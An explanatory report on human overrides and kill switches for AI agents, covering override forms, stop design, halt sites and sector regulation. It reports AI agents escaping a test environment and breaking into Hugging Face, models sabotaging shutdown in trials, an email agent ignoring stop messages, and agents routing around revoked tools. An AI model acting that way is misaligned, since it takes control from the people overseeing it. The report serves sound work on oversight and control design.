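# Human override of AI agents and whether existing sector guidance requires it

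## AI agents and the question of a duty to provide an override

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks through software tools, with limited human involvement. Given a customer's complaint, an agent may look up the order, refund the customer and close the ticket, whereas a chatbot would only write a reply. Companies now use agents to write software, process invoices and screen job applications. The more of this work an agent does unattended, the more it matters whether someone can step in. A human override is a way for an authorised person to change or end what an agent is doing, whatever the agent outputs. The bluntest form is a stop, or kill switch, but an override can also let the person redirect the work, take it over or reverse it.

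Very little law deals with AI agents by name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". But banks, hospitals and railways have used automated systems for decades, and their regulators have issued a good deal of guidance on controlling them. Some of that guidance may already require organisations to provide an override for their agents.

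### How an agent works

An online shop might put an agent in charge of refund requests. A customer might then write that a kettle arrived broken and ask for the £40 back.

The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot pay anyone on its own, because it has no connection to the shop's order records or payment gateway, the service that carries payments between a merchant and the banks. The agent program supplies that connection. It is ordinary software that runs the model, holds its access rights and turns its output into actions. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this program a "harness", and *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, calls it "scaffolding".

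To handle the refund, the agent program sends the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and a list of tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text requesting a lookup of order 1182. The agent program looks up the order in the database using a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service. It then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This time the model produces a tool call for a £40 refund on order 1182, which the agent program sends to the payment gateway with another credential. The gateway pays the refund and returns a confirmation. The process repeats once more to send an apologetic email, which completes the task.

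*Trustworthy agents*, an explanatory post by Claude developer Anthropic, describes in general terms the same cycle, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to check with a person.

Every effect on the outside world passes through the agent program. If the program does not forward the £40 instruction, no money moves, whatever text the model produces. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) separates the model from tool execution in its reference design, partly to make agents easier to govern. Because of this separation, typing "stop" into the chat window is a weak form of control, since the model receives the word as more text to process and may not respond as the person hoped. Switching off the agent program or cancelling its credential does not depend on the model's response. A well-behaved model is also not enough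 by itself. Anthropic lists four layers that jointly determine what an agent does (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment) and warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions.

### What changes for human control

Suppose the refund agent needs ten seconds for each request and an employee needs two minutes to check one properly. In an hour the agent can issue 360 refunds, but the employee can check only 30. If the agent starts approving claims it should reject and nobody notices for twenty minutes, it could issue up to 120 bad refunds in that time. Regulators worry about this mismatch. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms, told Reuters in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*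 (2025) that the new risk comes primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace". *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes the same problem already occurring in software engineering, where AI tools produce so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less and less effective.

Payment systems and trading programs acted faster than people could review long before language models existed. But people could read and test those programs in advance, and much of human control consisted of doing so. An agent does not follow a fixed script. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) includes in its definition that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths.

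The steps also affect one another, because the result of an early step becomes part of what the model works from later. A check that looks at one payment at a time will pass an ordinary £40 refund. It will also pass a £40 refund that the model issued after treating a sentence in the customer's message as an instruction from the shop, to a customer who had already received six refunds that month. Testing before launch catches many problems but can't cover every path, so somebody has to catch the rest while the agent is working. Agents are also working unattended for longer stretches, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, reports this trend for the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

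The shop could intervene anywhere if it had built the model, written the agent program and owned the payment gateway, but few businesses are in that position. A provider is an organisation that develops or supplies the model or the agent, and a deployer is one that uses the agent in its own business. The shop is a deployer. It may have bought the agent from a software company that rents the model from an AI laboratory. Both would then be providers, and Nannini and colleagues note that they can have different legal obligations. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. The payment gateway and the customer's bank are neither.

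Each of these parties controls a different part of the agent's operation. The laboratory can cut off access to the model but cannot recall a payment. The gateway can refuse the shop's credential, perhaps without knowing that an agent was using it. The shop, which answers to the customer, can shut the agent down if it runs on the shop's own machines. If the shop rents the agent as an online service, it may have only the controls that the software company chose to include. Interface discusses this division as the "many hands" problem, mainly because it makes it hard to work out who is liable after an agent has caused harm. The division makes it just as hard to stop the harm. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that when control is spread over so many actors, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

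Perez recounts an incident from July 2026 that illustrates how little the parties may know about each other. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Where a duty could come from

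One possible source of a duty to provide an override is a general AI law, which would cover AI across all sectors, but the existing laws leave large gaps. The AI Act requires a stop function only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues' mapping, a customer-service agent falls into that class if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems.

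The other source is guidance for the deployer's sector, meaning the expectations that a regulator or standard-setter publishes for that industry. Some of this guidance now addresses agents directly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. Breaking a binding rule is unlawful and is enough on its own for the regulator to act, whereas a firm that departs from guidance may have to explain why but has not necessarily broken any law.

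The same software can therefore carry different duties depending on who uses it. Financial regulators did not write their conduct rules for retailers like the kettle shop in the example. A bank that used an identical agent to refund disputed charges would have to meet its regulators' existing requirements for its systems, staff and treatment of customers.

If no law on AI agents requires an organisation to provide an override, do the rules of banking, medicine or transport already require one, explicitly or by implication?

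A duty to provide an override may be express or implied, and each needs different evidence. An express duty is stated in the text. If a rule said "a firm must be able to halt its automated systems immediately", the only remaining questions would be whether an agent counts as such a system and whether the rule applies to the firm. An implied duty is inferred from a text that requires only control, supervision or oversight, such as "a firm must maintain effective control of its automated systems". Under that rule, a bank might require an employee to approve any refund above £50, check a sample of refunds each evening, and argue that this is effective control. Its supervisor might answer that nobody controls a system they cannot halt. That answer has some force, but it depends on what "control" means, and the full argument rests on five premises that may hold for one text and fail for another.

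British financial regulation shows why an implied duty matters so much. Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply its existing rules to agents, including the senior managers regime, which holds bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and the consumer duty, which is meant to put customers' interests first. The FCA's *Mills Review* observes that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but it advises against rushing to write rules because it considers the FCA's outcomes-based approach the right foundation. Under that approach, the regulator specifies the result and leaves the means largely to the firm, so a bank may need an override even if the rulebook never mentions one.

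### How far agents have spread in regulated firms

Finance has the best figures, and they show that agents are widely used but have fairly limited autonomy. The main official source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a technology news site's account of the results, 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of the use is advisory. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms, executed actions within predefined rules at 46%, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments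 or approve customer outcomes. A British bank with an agent that pays refunds by itself would therefore be an early adopter. The Cambridge survey, which covered 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 23% past the pilot stage. Participation was voluntary and firms reported on themselves, so keen adopters may be over-represented.

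Neither survey covers hospitals or transport operators, so the finance figures should not be applied to them. Within finance, the surveys also suggest that divided control, as in the refund example, is common. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's sample, 63% of firms had internal workflows that run on outside companies' models. In the British survey, outside suppliers accounted for 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to DIGIT. Of the firms that took the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Without monitoring, a firm may not notice when it needs to use an override.

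The Bank of England's concern has since grown. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wrote that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. Firms and their supervisors don't yet agree on who should answer for the results. When the Cambridge researchers asked who should be responsible for AI, 38% of regulators said primarily the regulated firm, compared with 18% of firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was that it depends on the case. The two groups agree more readily that current guidance is unclear, with 69% of firms and 79% of regulators ranking clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority.

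## What counts as a human override

Some useful controls on an AI agent do not count as a human override. If a supervisor asks a bank whether it can override its refund agent, the bank might point to one of these controls, such as a screen where staff watch the payments go out, a cap of £5,000 a day, a complaints desk, or a line in the agent's instructions telling it to obey employees.

A control counts as an override only if a person triggers it, which rules out the daily cap. It must also change or end the agent's work while that work is under way, which rules out the screen and the complaints desk. Finally, it must take effect even if the model produces text that refuses, argues or promises to comply later, which rules out the line in the instructions.

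The person must also be authorised, because an agent can be too easy to stop as well as too hard. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told it to.

### Six forms of override

An employee at the kettle shop can refuse an action at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. The agent program holds the £40 refund, and if the employee clicks "no", it never forwards the payment. The model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and continues. It might ask the customer for a photograph of the kettle or request two refunds of £20. So a refusal blocks one action but not other routes to the same goal, and the employee can't use the gate to refuse actions that the designers left outside it. *The 2025 AI Agent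 Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation for thirty agent products, found that browser agents with approval gates used them only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying.

A pause suspends the whole run. The agent program keeps the conversation and the results so far, starts no new step, and waits until somebody resumes or ends the task. This gives the employee time to find out why one customer has received six refunds, but it doesn't correct anything. A refund that has already reached the payment gateway still goes through, and if the employee resumes the task later, the model may be working from an outdated order record.

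Redirecting changes the agent's course without ending the task. The employee might take away the refund tool, so that the agent can still look up orders and write emails but can't pay anyone, or cut a proposed refund from £40 to £20 before it is paid. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats these as separate kinds of interruption, "narrow" and "modify". Typing "only handle delivery complaints from now on" is weaker, because the model may not follow it. Even an enforced redirection leaves the same model choosing the steps, so it suits an agent with the wrong task better than one that is malfunctioning. Two of the five browser agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gave users no easy way to steer a task once it had begun.

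Sometimes the employee will want to take over the case and finish it herself. The agent program then blocks further tool calls on the case, and she issues the refund and writes to the customer. If the agent keeps working, both of them may pay the customer. A takeover requires someone who still knows how to do the work and has access to the order system, and it is far slower than leaving the case to the agent.

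A stop ends the agent's run, and any later work starts as a new task. It does not reverse refunds already paid, and it can leave a job half done, with the money sent but not the apology. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented pause or stop for 20 of the 30 products and none for four others that run autonomously, while some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from service. A shop on such a platform might have to halt its invoice agent to stop its refund agent. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have undocumented stops.

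Reversing means undoing what the agent has already done. Tallam says this requires a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state to return to, and a compensating action for each effect on the outside world, such as cancelling a booking the agent made. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensating action. Tallam therefore proposes classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all reversible, and allowing the irreversible ones only where the organisation's policy explicitly authorises them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's undo feature can rewind edits the agent made directly to files, but not changes it made through the command line. Approval gates are most useful for irreversible actions, because refusing the action beforehand is the only way to avoid its effects entirely.

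### Asking an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety specialist and a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an AI agent while telling it in plain English to stop. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through messaging apps. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so.

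Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was far larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent program condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

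Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's screenshot on his blog. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise gave her no more control than her original instruction had.

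Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. These accounts all rest on Yue's posts, but they agree that typing to the agent did not stop it and that intervening at the computer did.

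Yue's three messages probably failed to stop the agent because none of them matched a stop phrase. OpenClaw's agent program compares each incoming message with a list of these phrases, and a match ends the run without involving the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the list had contained six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt) alongside a separate "/stop" command. The whole message had to match. If Yue's copy used that list, her messages went to the model as more text to process, whereas the word "stop" alone would have ended the run. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of her phrases.

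The same word in the same chat window can therefore be a request or an override, depending on whether the model or the agent program handles it. A longer list of stop phrases helps, but it still does not include "please stop deleting my emails". By default, OpenClaw passes a message like that to the model as guidance for the task in progress. OpenClaw also tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes, which is another request.

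Yue's original instruction, "Don't act until I tell you to," had the same weakness. It told the model to wait for approval, but it existed only as a sentence in the model's input, and the program dropped it when condensing that input. An approval gate in the agent program would have blocked each deletion until Yue approved it, whether or not the model still had the instruction.

Firmer wording doesn't solve this. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was moved into the system prompt, the standing text that is supposed to take priority over what the user types. Perez cautions that the scenarios were artificial and that nobody knows how often models resist in ordinary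 use. Yue's case doesn't depend on such resistance, since losing one sentence was enough.

### Controls that resemble an override

Monitoring lets a person see what an agent is doing, but an employee who sees it issuing bad refunds needs another control to do anything about them.

A review or an appeal comes after the decision. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly rejected can complain, and an employee can pay the £40, but the agent may go on rejecting other people's claims for the same reason. The boundary between these and reversal is blurred. Staff are overriding the agent if they stop the run and recall that afternoon's refunds, but it is ordinary correction if an auditor finds the errors a month later and the shop writes to the customers.

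Automatic limits and circuit breakers work without a person. The program halts the agent when a measure passes a preset threshold, and it can do so at any hour and faster than an employee could react. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and then call a person, and notes that certified flight-control systems can overrule the pilots. But a limit responds only to what its designers thought to measure. The shop's agent could issue 120 bad refunds in twenty minutes. At £40 each, these would total £4,800, so a cap of £5,000 a day would not stop them.

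A human override and an automated intervention may use the same technical operation. In Tallam's design, software applies a policy and issues pauses and rollbacks itself. These would count as human overrides only if an employee could also trigger them.

Withdrawing a product from the market is different because it isn't aimed at any particular agent's work. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. An agent running on one of those models would have lost it in the middle of a task, whether or not anything was wrong. The business using that agent might have experienced the withdrawal as a fault.

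### Hard cases

An employee who approves every refund without reading the request still has an override, because the refund would not go through if she refused it. But if the agent sends requests far faster than she can check them, her approval is a formality for most of them, because she has no basis for deciding whether to refuse.

If the software company that supplies the agent is the only one able to stop it, an override exists but the shop doesn't have it. The shop is in much the same position as Yue, except that it has to phone a company and ask instead of asking a model. A contract requiring the supplier to act within a minute would help, but the shop would still depend on someone else's staff. A rule that requires "the firm" to be able to halt its systems would raise this problem.

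A pause may also reach only part of the system. Some agents hand portions of a task to sub-agents, which run alongside the main agent. If the main agent pauses and its sub-agents keep paying refunds, the employee has overridden only the main agent. OpenClaw's "/stop" command also ends any sub-agents that the run started. Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate key combination for stopping background sub-agents, which the user must press twice within three seconds, and sessions in its agent view keep running while the user is away. Programmers may well want work to continue in the background, but it means that one key does not stop everything in Claude Code.

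An organisation with a working stop function has no override until someone present knows about the function and can use it. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The same problem arises when the only person who knows a stop command is an engineer on holiday. Perhaps Yue was in a similar position, since one word might have been enough to trigger a stop that worked.

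People may not press a stop button even when they know about it. At a station near Boston in February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

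### The Singapore principle and the stop button

In May 2026 Singapore convened AI companies, government safety institutes and academics to agree on priorities for AI safety research and good practice for managing agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including Yue, contributed to the resulting consensus. Its principle of interruptibility says that the people operating an agent should be able to pause, redirect and stop it and undo its actions, safely and at any time, by means the agent cannot tamper with. The consensus treats approval gates separately, as part of human oversight.

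A stop button is an older, narrower idea. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase for high-risk systems, and industrial machinery has long had them. Perez cites ISO 13850, an international standard for emergency stops, under which a single human action triggers a stop that takes priority over every other function. Perez objects that this is too simple because it reduces the choice to running or not running. A stop button on the Mac mini would have saved whatever emails the agent had not yet deleted. The Singapore principle would also call for a way to pause the agent while Yue worked out what it was doing, and a way to recover the deleted emails.

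The button's one advantage is that a frightened person can use it. The Singapore principle calls for four capabilities but doesn't require that any of them work with a single action, and an operator may be slower with four menus than with one button. The principle also calls for reversal, which is impossible to achieve in full because nobody can undo an email that an agent has sent. A workable reading is that operators should be able to reverse whatever is reversible and that the agent should ask before doing anything that isn't.

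Under the accompanying guidance, developers build the controls outside the model's reasoning, deployers decide when to use them, and whoever runs the computing environment is responsible for undoing the agent's effects there. None of this has legal force, but where a binding rule requires only "effective control", a regulator could look to what specialists already regard as good practice when deciding what the rule means for a firm that uses agents.

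## How an agent is stopped and what a stop leaves behind

Several companies run parts of the kettle shop's refund agent, so a manager who wants to stop it has to choose where to do so.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside those servers, and the power supply.

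The model provider can stop the model from producing text for the shop's agent, which leaves the agent with no next step. But the agent program may still send the gateway any refund request it has already received from the model.

The deployer normally controls the tool interfaces. The shop can withdraw the agent's access to the payment gateway, which ends refunds by that route but leaves the agent running. The agent then gets an error instead of a confirmation, and Perez warns that it may retry, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. For example, an agent that can't refund £40 might email the customer a £40 voucher instead.

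The deployer or its cloud company can shut down the agent program's server, which ends the cycle that turns the model's text into actions. The model remains available to its other users. However, the program can start again somewhere else, sometimes without anyone intending it. Hosting services often restart crashed programs and may treat a killed process as a crash.

The provider can also stop the model's servers from answering requests. The agent program then keeps running, along with any tool calls it has already sent. This halt may be far broader than the shop needs, because the same servers probably answer other customers. It may also fail to stop the agent if the program is set to switch to another provider's model when the first stops responding.

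Controls on processors are still mostly proposals. Perez names chip makers and regulators as the parties in control, but notes that export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, not how the chips operate afterwards. He cites a proposal for a chip that works only while it holds a licence key, which someone has to renew periodically. A utility or data centre can cut the electricity without any new technology, but this stops only the equipment on that supply and may corrupt the logs that would show what the agent had done.

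The July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another place to intervene, the channel through which agents communicate. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have made it harder for the agents to work together, though it would not have halted any of them.

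Halting an agent, at any site, cannot reverse some of its effects, including altered records in the deployer's own systems. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers similar material. It describes "intervention levels" that run from the physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an owner, not necessarily the AI's developer, with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown. The levels include the network, which Perez doesn't list separately. A network operator could block the single internet address an agent is using, or disconnect many addresses at once.

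That choice between a narrow and a broad halt exists at every level. An infrastructure operator, for example, can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues say whoever orders a shutdown should look for the least disruptive measure that will work. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only have to cut off that customer's access. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, and more coordination among those who control them.

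They would also have officials ask how anyone will verify that a shutdown has worked. This is hard because a halt can look complete to the people who made it. The payment gateway's staff would see the refunds stop, but not the vouchers still going out by email.

For a deployer like the shop, the tool interfaces and the agent program's server are the best places to start. The agent can affect the outside world only through them, so a block there works even if the model is still producing text, and it doesn't disrupt anyone else's business. A halt by the model provider is a useful backup if the shop's own controls fail. The shop would have to arrange this beforehand, since the provider is unlikely to cut off a customer's agent within seconds at the request of a caller it doesn't know.

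### Building a stop that works

Suppose the shop gives its manager a stop button on the staff screen. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to stop them, so every step from her click to the end of the refunds should work without the agent's cooperation.

The button adds a line to a small database, marking run 5083 as halted and recording who halted it and when. The agent must not be able to change that line. Many agents can edit files and run commands on the server where they work, so if the shop kept the stop flag in a file there, an agent could delete it, perhaps while cleaning up files.

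In *Response to Consultation*, Stephen T applies the same reasoning to limits on what an agent may spend and whom it may pay. Stephen T is an independent fraud specialist who was responding to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, so these are one practitioner's proposals and not the board's policy. He wants software outside the model's environment, such as a payment gateway or a ledger system, to enforce the limits. The settings of that software need protection too, because "a boundary that can be silently rewritten is not a boundary". Perez describes a similar threat in the chemical industry. In 2017, investigators found malware named Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and was discovered only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

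The agent program looks up the run's line in the database before it forwards any tool call. If the line shows that the manager has halted the run, the program refuses the call. It should also refuse if the database doesn't respond, which engineers call failing closed. The drawback is that a database fault would then stop every agent in the shop. Process plants commonly accept the same drawback so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

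This kind of check takes effect only between tool calls. If each call refunds one customer, at most one refund can go through after the manager's click. If the agent can submit a file of 500 refunds in a single call, one successful check lets all 500 go through. A shop that wants a quick stop must keep its tool calls small or build tools that repeat the check as they work through a file.

The check also depends on the agent program working properly. Revoking the agent's credential at the gateway doesn't depend on this, because the gateway then refuses the payment whatever the program sends. But an agent may hold more than one credential for the same service. When the program logs in, the gateway may issue a session token, a temporary pass that lasts an hour, say. Cancelling the original key can leave the token working until it expires. Stephen T says the revocation has to reach every credential,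 live session and tool, along with any credential the agent has handed to a sub-agent, and that "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation".

Revoking an agent's access is much easier if the agent has its own credentials. If the shop's website and its refund agent share one gateway key, the manager can't cut off the agent without also closing the checkout. Stephen T recommends giving each agent a unique identity, with credentials that expire and cover only what it needs.

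The stop has to end any sub-agents, but an agent can also leave work with other systems that can finish it without the agent. For example, it might have asked the email service to send 200 messages at nine the next morning, and the service will send them even if the agent has been stopped. Perez says a clean stop must close each of these scheduled tasks and outstanding instructions in turn. To make that possible, the agent program must keep a register of everything it starts on other systems, adding each entry as the work starts. Otherwise the manager's staff will have to search every connected service for leftover tasks.

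### Pausing, resuming and keeping a record

An agent program needs its saved state to resume after a pause. A program that keeps this state only in its server's memory will lose it if the server restarts. Some companies therefore run agents on software that saves each completed step to a database, so that the work can wait for days and continue from the next step. *Scaling Agentic Workflows with Temporal Cloud*, a summary by the machine-learning software company ZenML, lists agents among the workloads that OpenAI runs on one such service, Temporal Cloud. These workloads run for a long time, depend on code that may fail, and need their state preserved.

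This durability can make an agent harder to stop. If an employee kills the agent's process, software designed to recover from crashes may restart the work from the last saved step. To stop the work, staff have to cancel the task in the system that tracks it. Yue stopped her email agent by killing the processes on her Mac mini, but the same action might have stopped an agent with durable state for only a few seconds.

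Resuming a paused system can also cause problems. OpenAI described an outage that began when a protective circuit breaker suspended some scheduling operations in the software that assigns computing capacity to its models. Other automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once. They took multiple inference engines, the programs that run the models, out of service together and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes.

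The refund agent could fail in the same way after a long pause. If customers' messages and half-approved refunds pile up during the pause, an employee who presses "resume" may release them all, including refunds that a colleague has already paid by hand. On resuming, the agent program should discard the waiting tool calls or check each one against the current order record.

Logs also have to survive the halt. The safest arrangement is for the agent program to send each entry to a separate machine as it works, with permission to add entries but not edit them. The program should log each tool call both before and after making it. If the log shows that the program was about to send a £40 refund but contains no result, the manager knows which payment to check with the gateway. A log of only completed calls would omit that refund, so she would have no reason to check.

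Stephen T adds that records should identify the particular agent and the person or organisation behind it, carry timestamps from synchronised clocks and reveal any tampering. Someone other than the agent's vendor should be able to verify the records. Synchronised clocks let an investigator compare the shop's log with the gateway's and tell whether a refund left before or after the stop.

### How quickly a stop takes effect

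Few organisations publish measurements of how fast they can stop an agent. The clearest figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 description of the central system that tracks and stops jobs on the company's research computers. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November on safeguards from training to public release, gives the same figure.

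*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from a model, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated. The system fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all the requests it governs until it is working again. Monitoring software can also pause a job without waiting for a person.

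The 35-second delay is a maximum, and it comes from a cache. Instead of checking permission afresh for every request, the system reuses a recent answer for a short time, so a job that had permission just before the stop order keeps it until that answer expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate. Stephen T proposes a similar check on an agent's credentials and authority at or near the moment it acts, and describes such checks as light and easy to cache, but OpenAI's experience shows that caching can delay a stop. The shop could probably do without a cache, since one database lookup per refund is little work, whereas a laboratory has vastly more requests to check.

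At ten seconds per request, a 35-second delay would let the refund agent deal with three or four more customers, which would be a good result for the shop. But the delay is measured from the decision to intervene until the model's output stops, so it excludes the time taken to notice the problem. A command that the model issued just before the stop may still be running on another machine. OpenAI also has an advantage over most deployers because it controls the models, the computers and the programs that connect them. Control Room covers the company's research on its most advanced models, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is extending it to other research, but it doesn't cover customers' agents. OpenAI says that its public services have a more centralised design and their own means of taking a model offline, but 凤凰网 doesn't report how long those take.

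A deployer can test how quickly its stop works by pressing the button during a drill and timing how long it takes for the last credential to fail. Stephen T recommends that financial firms set a target for the time from decision to full deactivation and hold regular exercises like those for disaster recovery. According to Perez, Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard asks developers to describe how long a rollback or feature shutoff takes to reach every endpoint. Many banks seem underprepared. In a 2026 survey cited by Stephen T and run by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance services, 34% of 230 American banking professionals named kill-switch protocols as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared.

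### Safe states and the three stop categories

A stop should leave a system in a safe state, where it does no further harm and staff can inspect or restart it. Switching the system off doesn't always achieve this. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak the operators feared. Escalators also have two kinds of stop. In Washington's metro, a "glide stop" for ordinary use brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches, while the emergency stop worked at once and could throw riders off their feet.

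IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it keeps power until it comes to a controlled halt, then loses it. Category 2 is also a controlled halt, but the power stays on afterwards. A robot arm carrying a sheet of glass might drop it in a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the arm would slow down, put the glass on a bench and switch off. In a category 2 stop, it would stop in mid-air and hold the glass there, with its motors still powered.

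The standard wasn't written for AI agents, but its categories fit them fairly well if "power" means the running program and credentials that let an agent act.

- **Category 0:** The shop kills the agent program and revokes every credential at once, whatever the agent is doing.
- **Category 1:** The agent program accepts no new work. It completes or abandons the step in progress, finishes its log, and only then loses its credentials and shuts down.
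- **Category 2:** The agent program makes no further tool calls, but it keeps its saved state and its credentials so that it can resume. This is the pause described earlier.

For the refund agent, there is little difference between an immediate cut and an orderly halt. Each refund is a single payment, so an immediate cut leaves at worst one customer without an apology. The difference grows when a task has several steps that must agree with one another, and an orderly halt is then the better default. An immediate cut makes more sense if the agent is doing damage faster than the cut would, for instance by deleting the shop's order records. A pause is the easiest to undo, so it suits an employee who only suspects a mistake. It is a poor response to a suspected break-in, because the credentials still work and an attacker could use them.

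An orderly halt can also get stuck waiting for a bank's reply that never comes. A sensible design gives it a deadline, perhaps 20 seconds, after which the immediate cut happens automatically.

An agent without power may have left instructions on a dozen other companies' systems, whereas a saw without power is harmless once its blade has visibly stopped. Perez notes that the AI Act requires certain systems to halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term. Perez argues that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which sites someone halted and what they preserved at each.

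### A stop halfway through a supplier payment

Suppose the kettle shop has a second agent that pays its suppliers. A packaging company has sent an invoice for £3,000. After comparing the invoice with the shop's order, the agent has two tool calls to make. The first instructs the bank to pay, and the second marks the invoice as paid in the ledger, the shop's accounting record. An employee presses stop after the instruction has reached the bank but before the ledger has changed.

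With an immediate cut, the bank still carries out the £3,000 payment, but the ledger shows the invoice as due. If the agent program stopped before the bank's reply arrived, its log contains a payment attempt without a result, and the shop can't tell from its own records whether the money has gone. The greatest danger is that the agent, when someone restarts it, will find the unpaid invoice in the ledger and pay another £3,000.

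A standard protection against paying an invoice twice is an idempotency key, which is a reference unique to that invoice. The agent program attaches it to the payment, and the bank refuses a second instruction with the same reference. This works only if the bank's system supports it and the restarted program generates the same reference. Otherwise, a person has to compare the bank statement with the ledger before the agent runs again.

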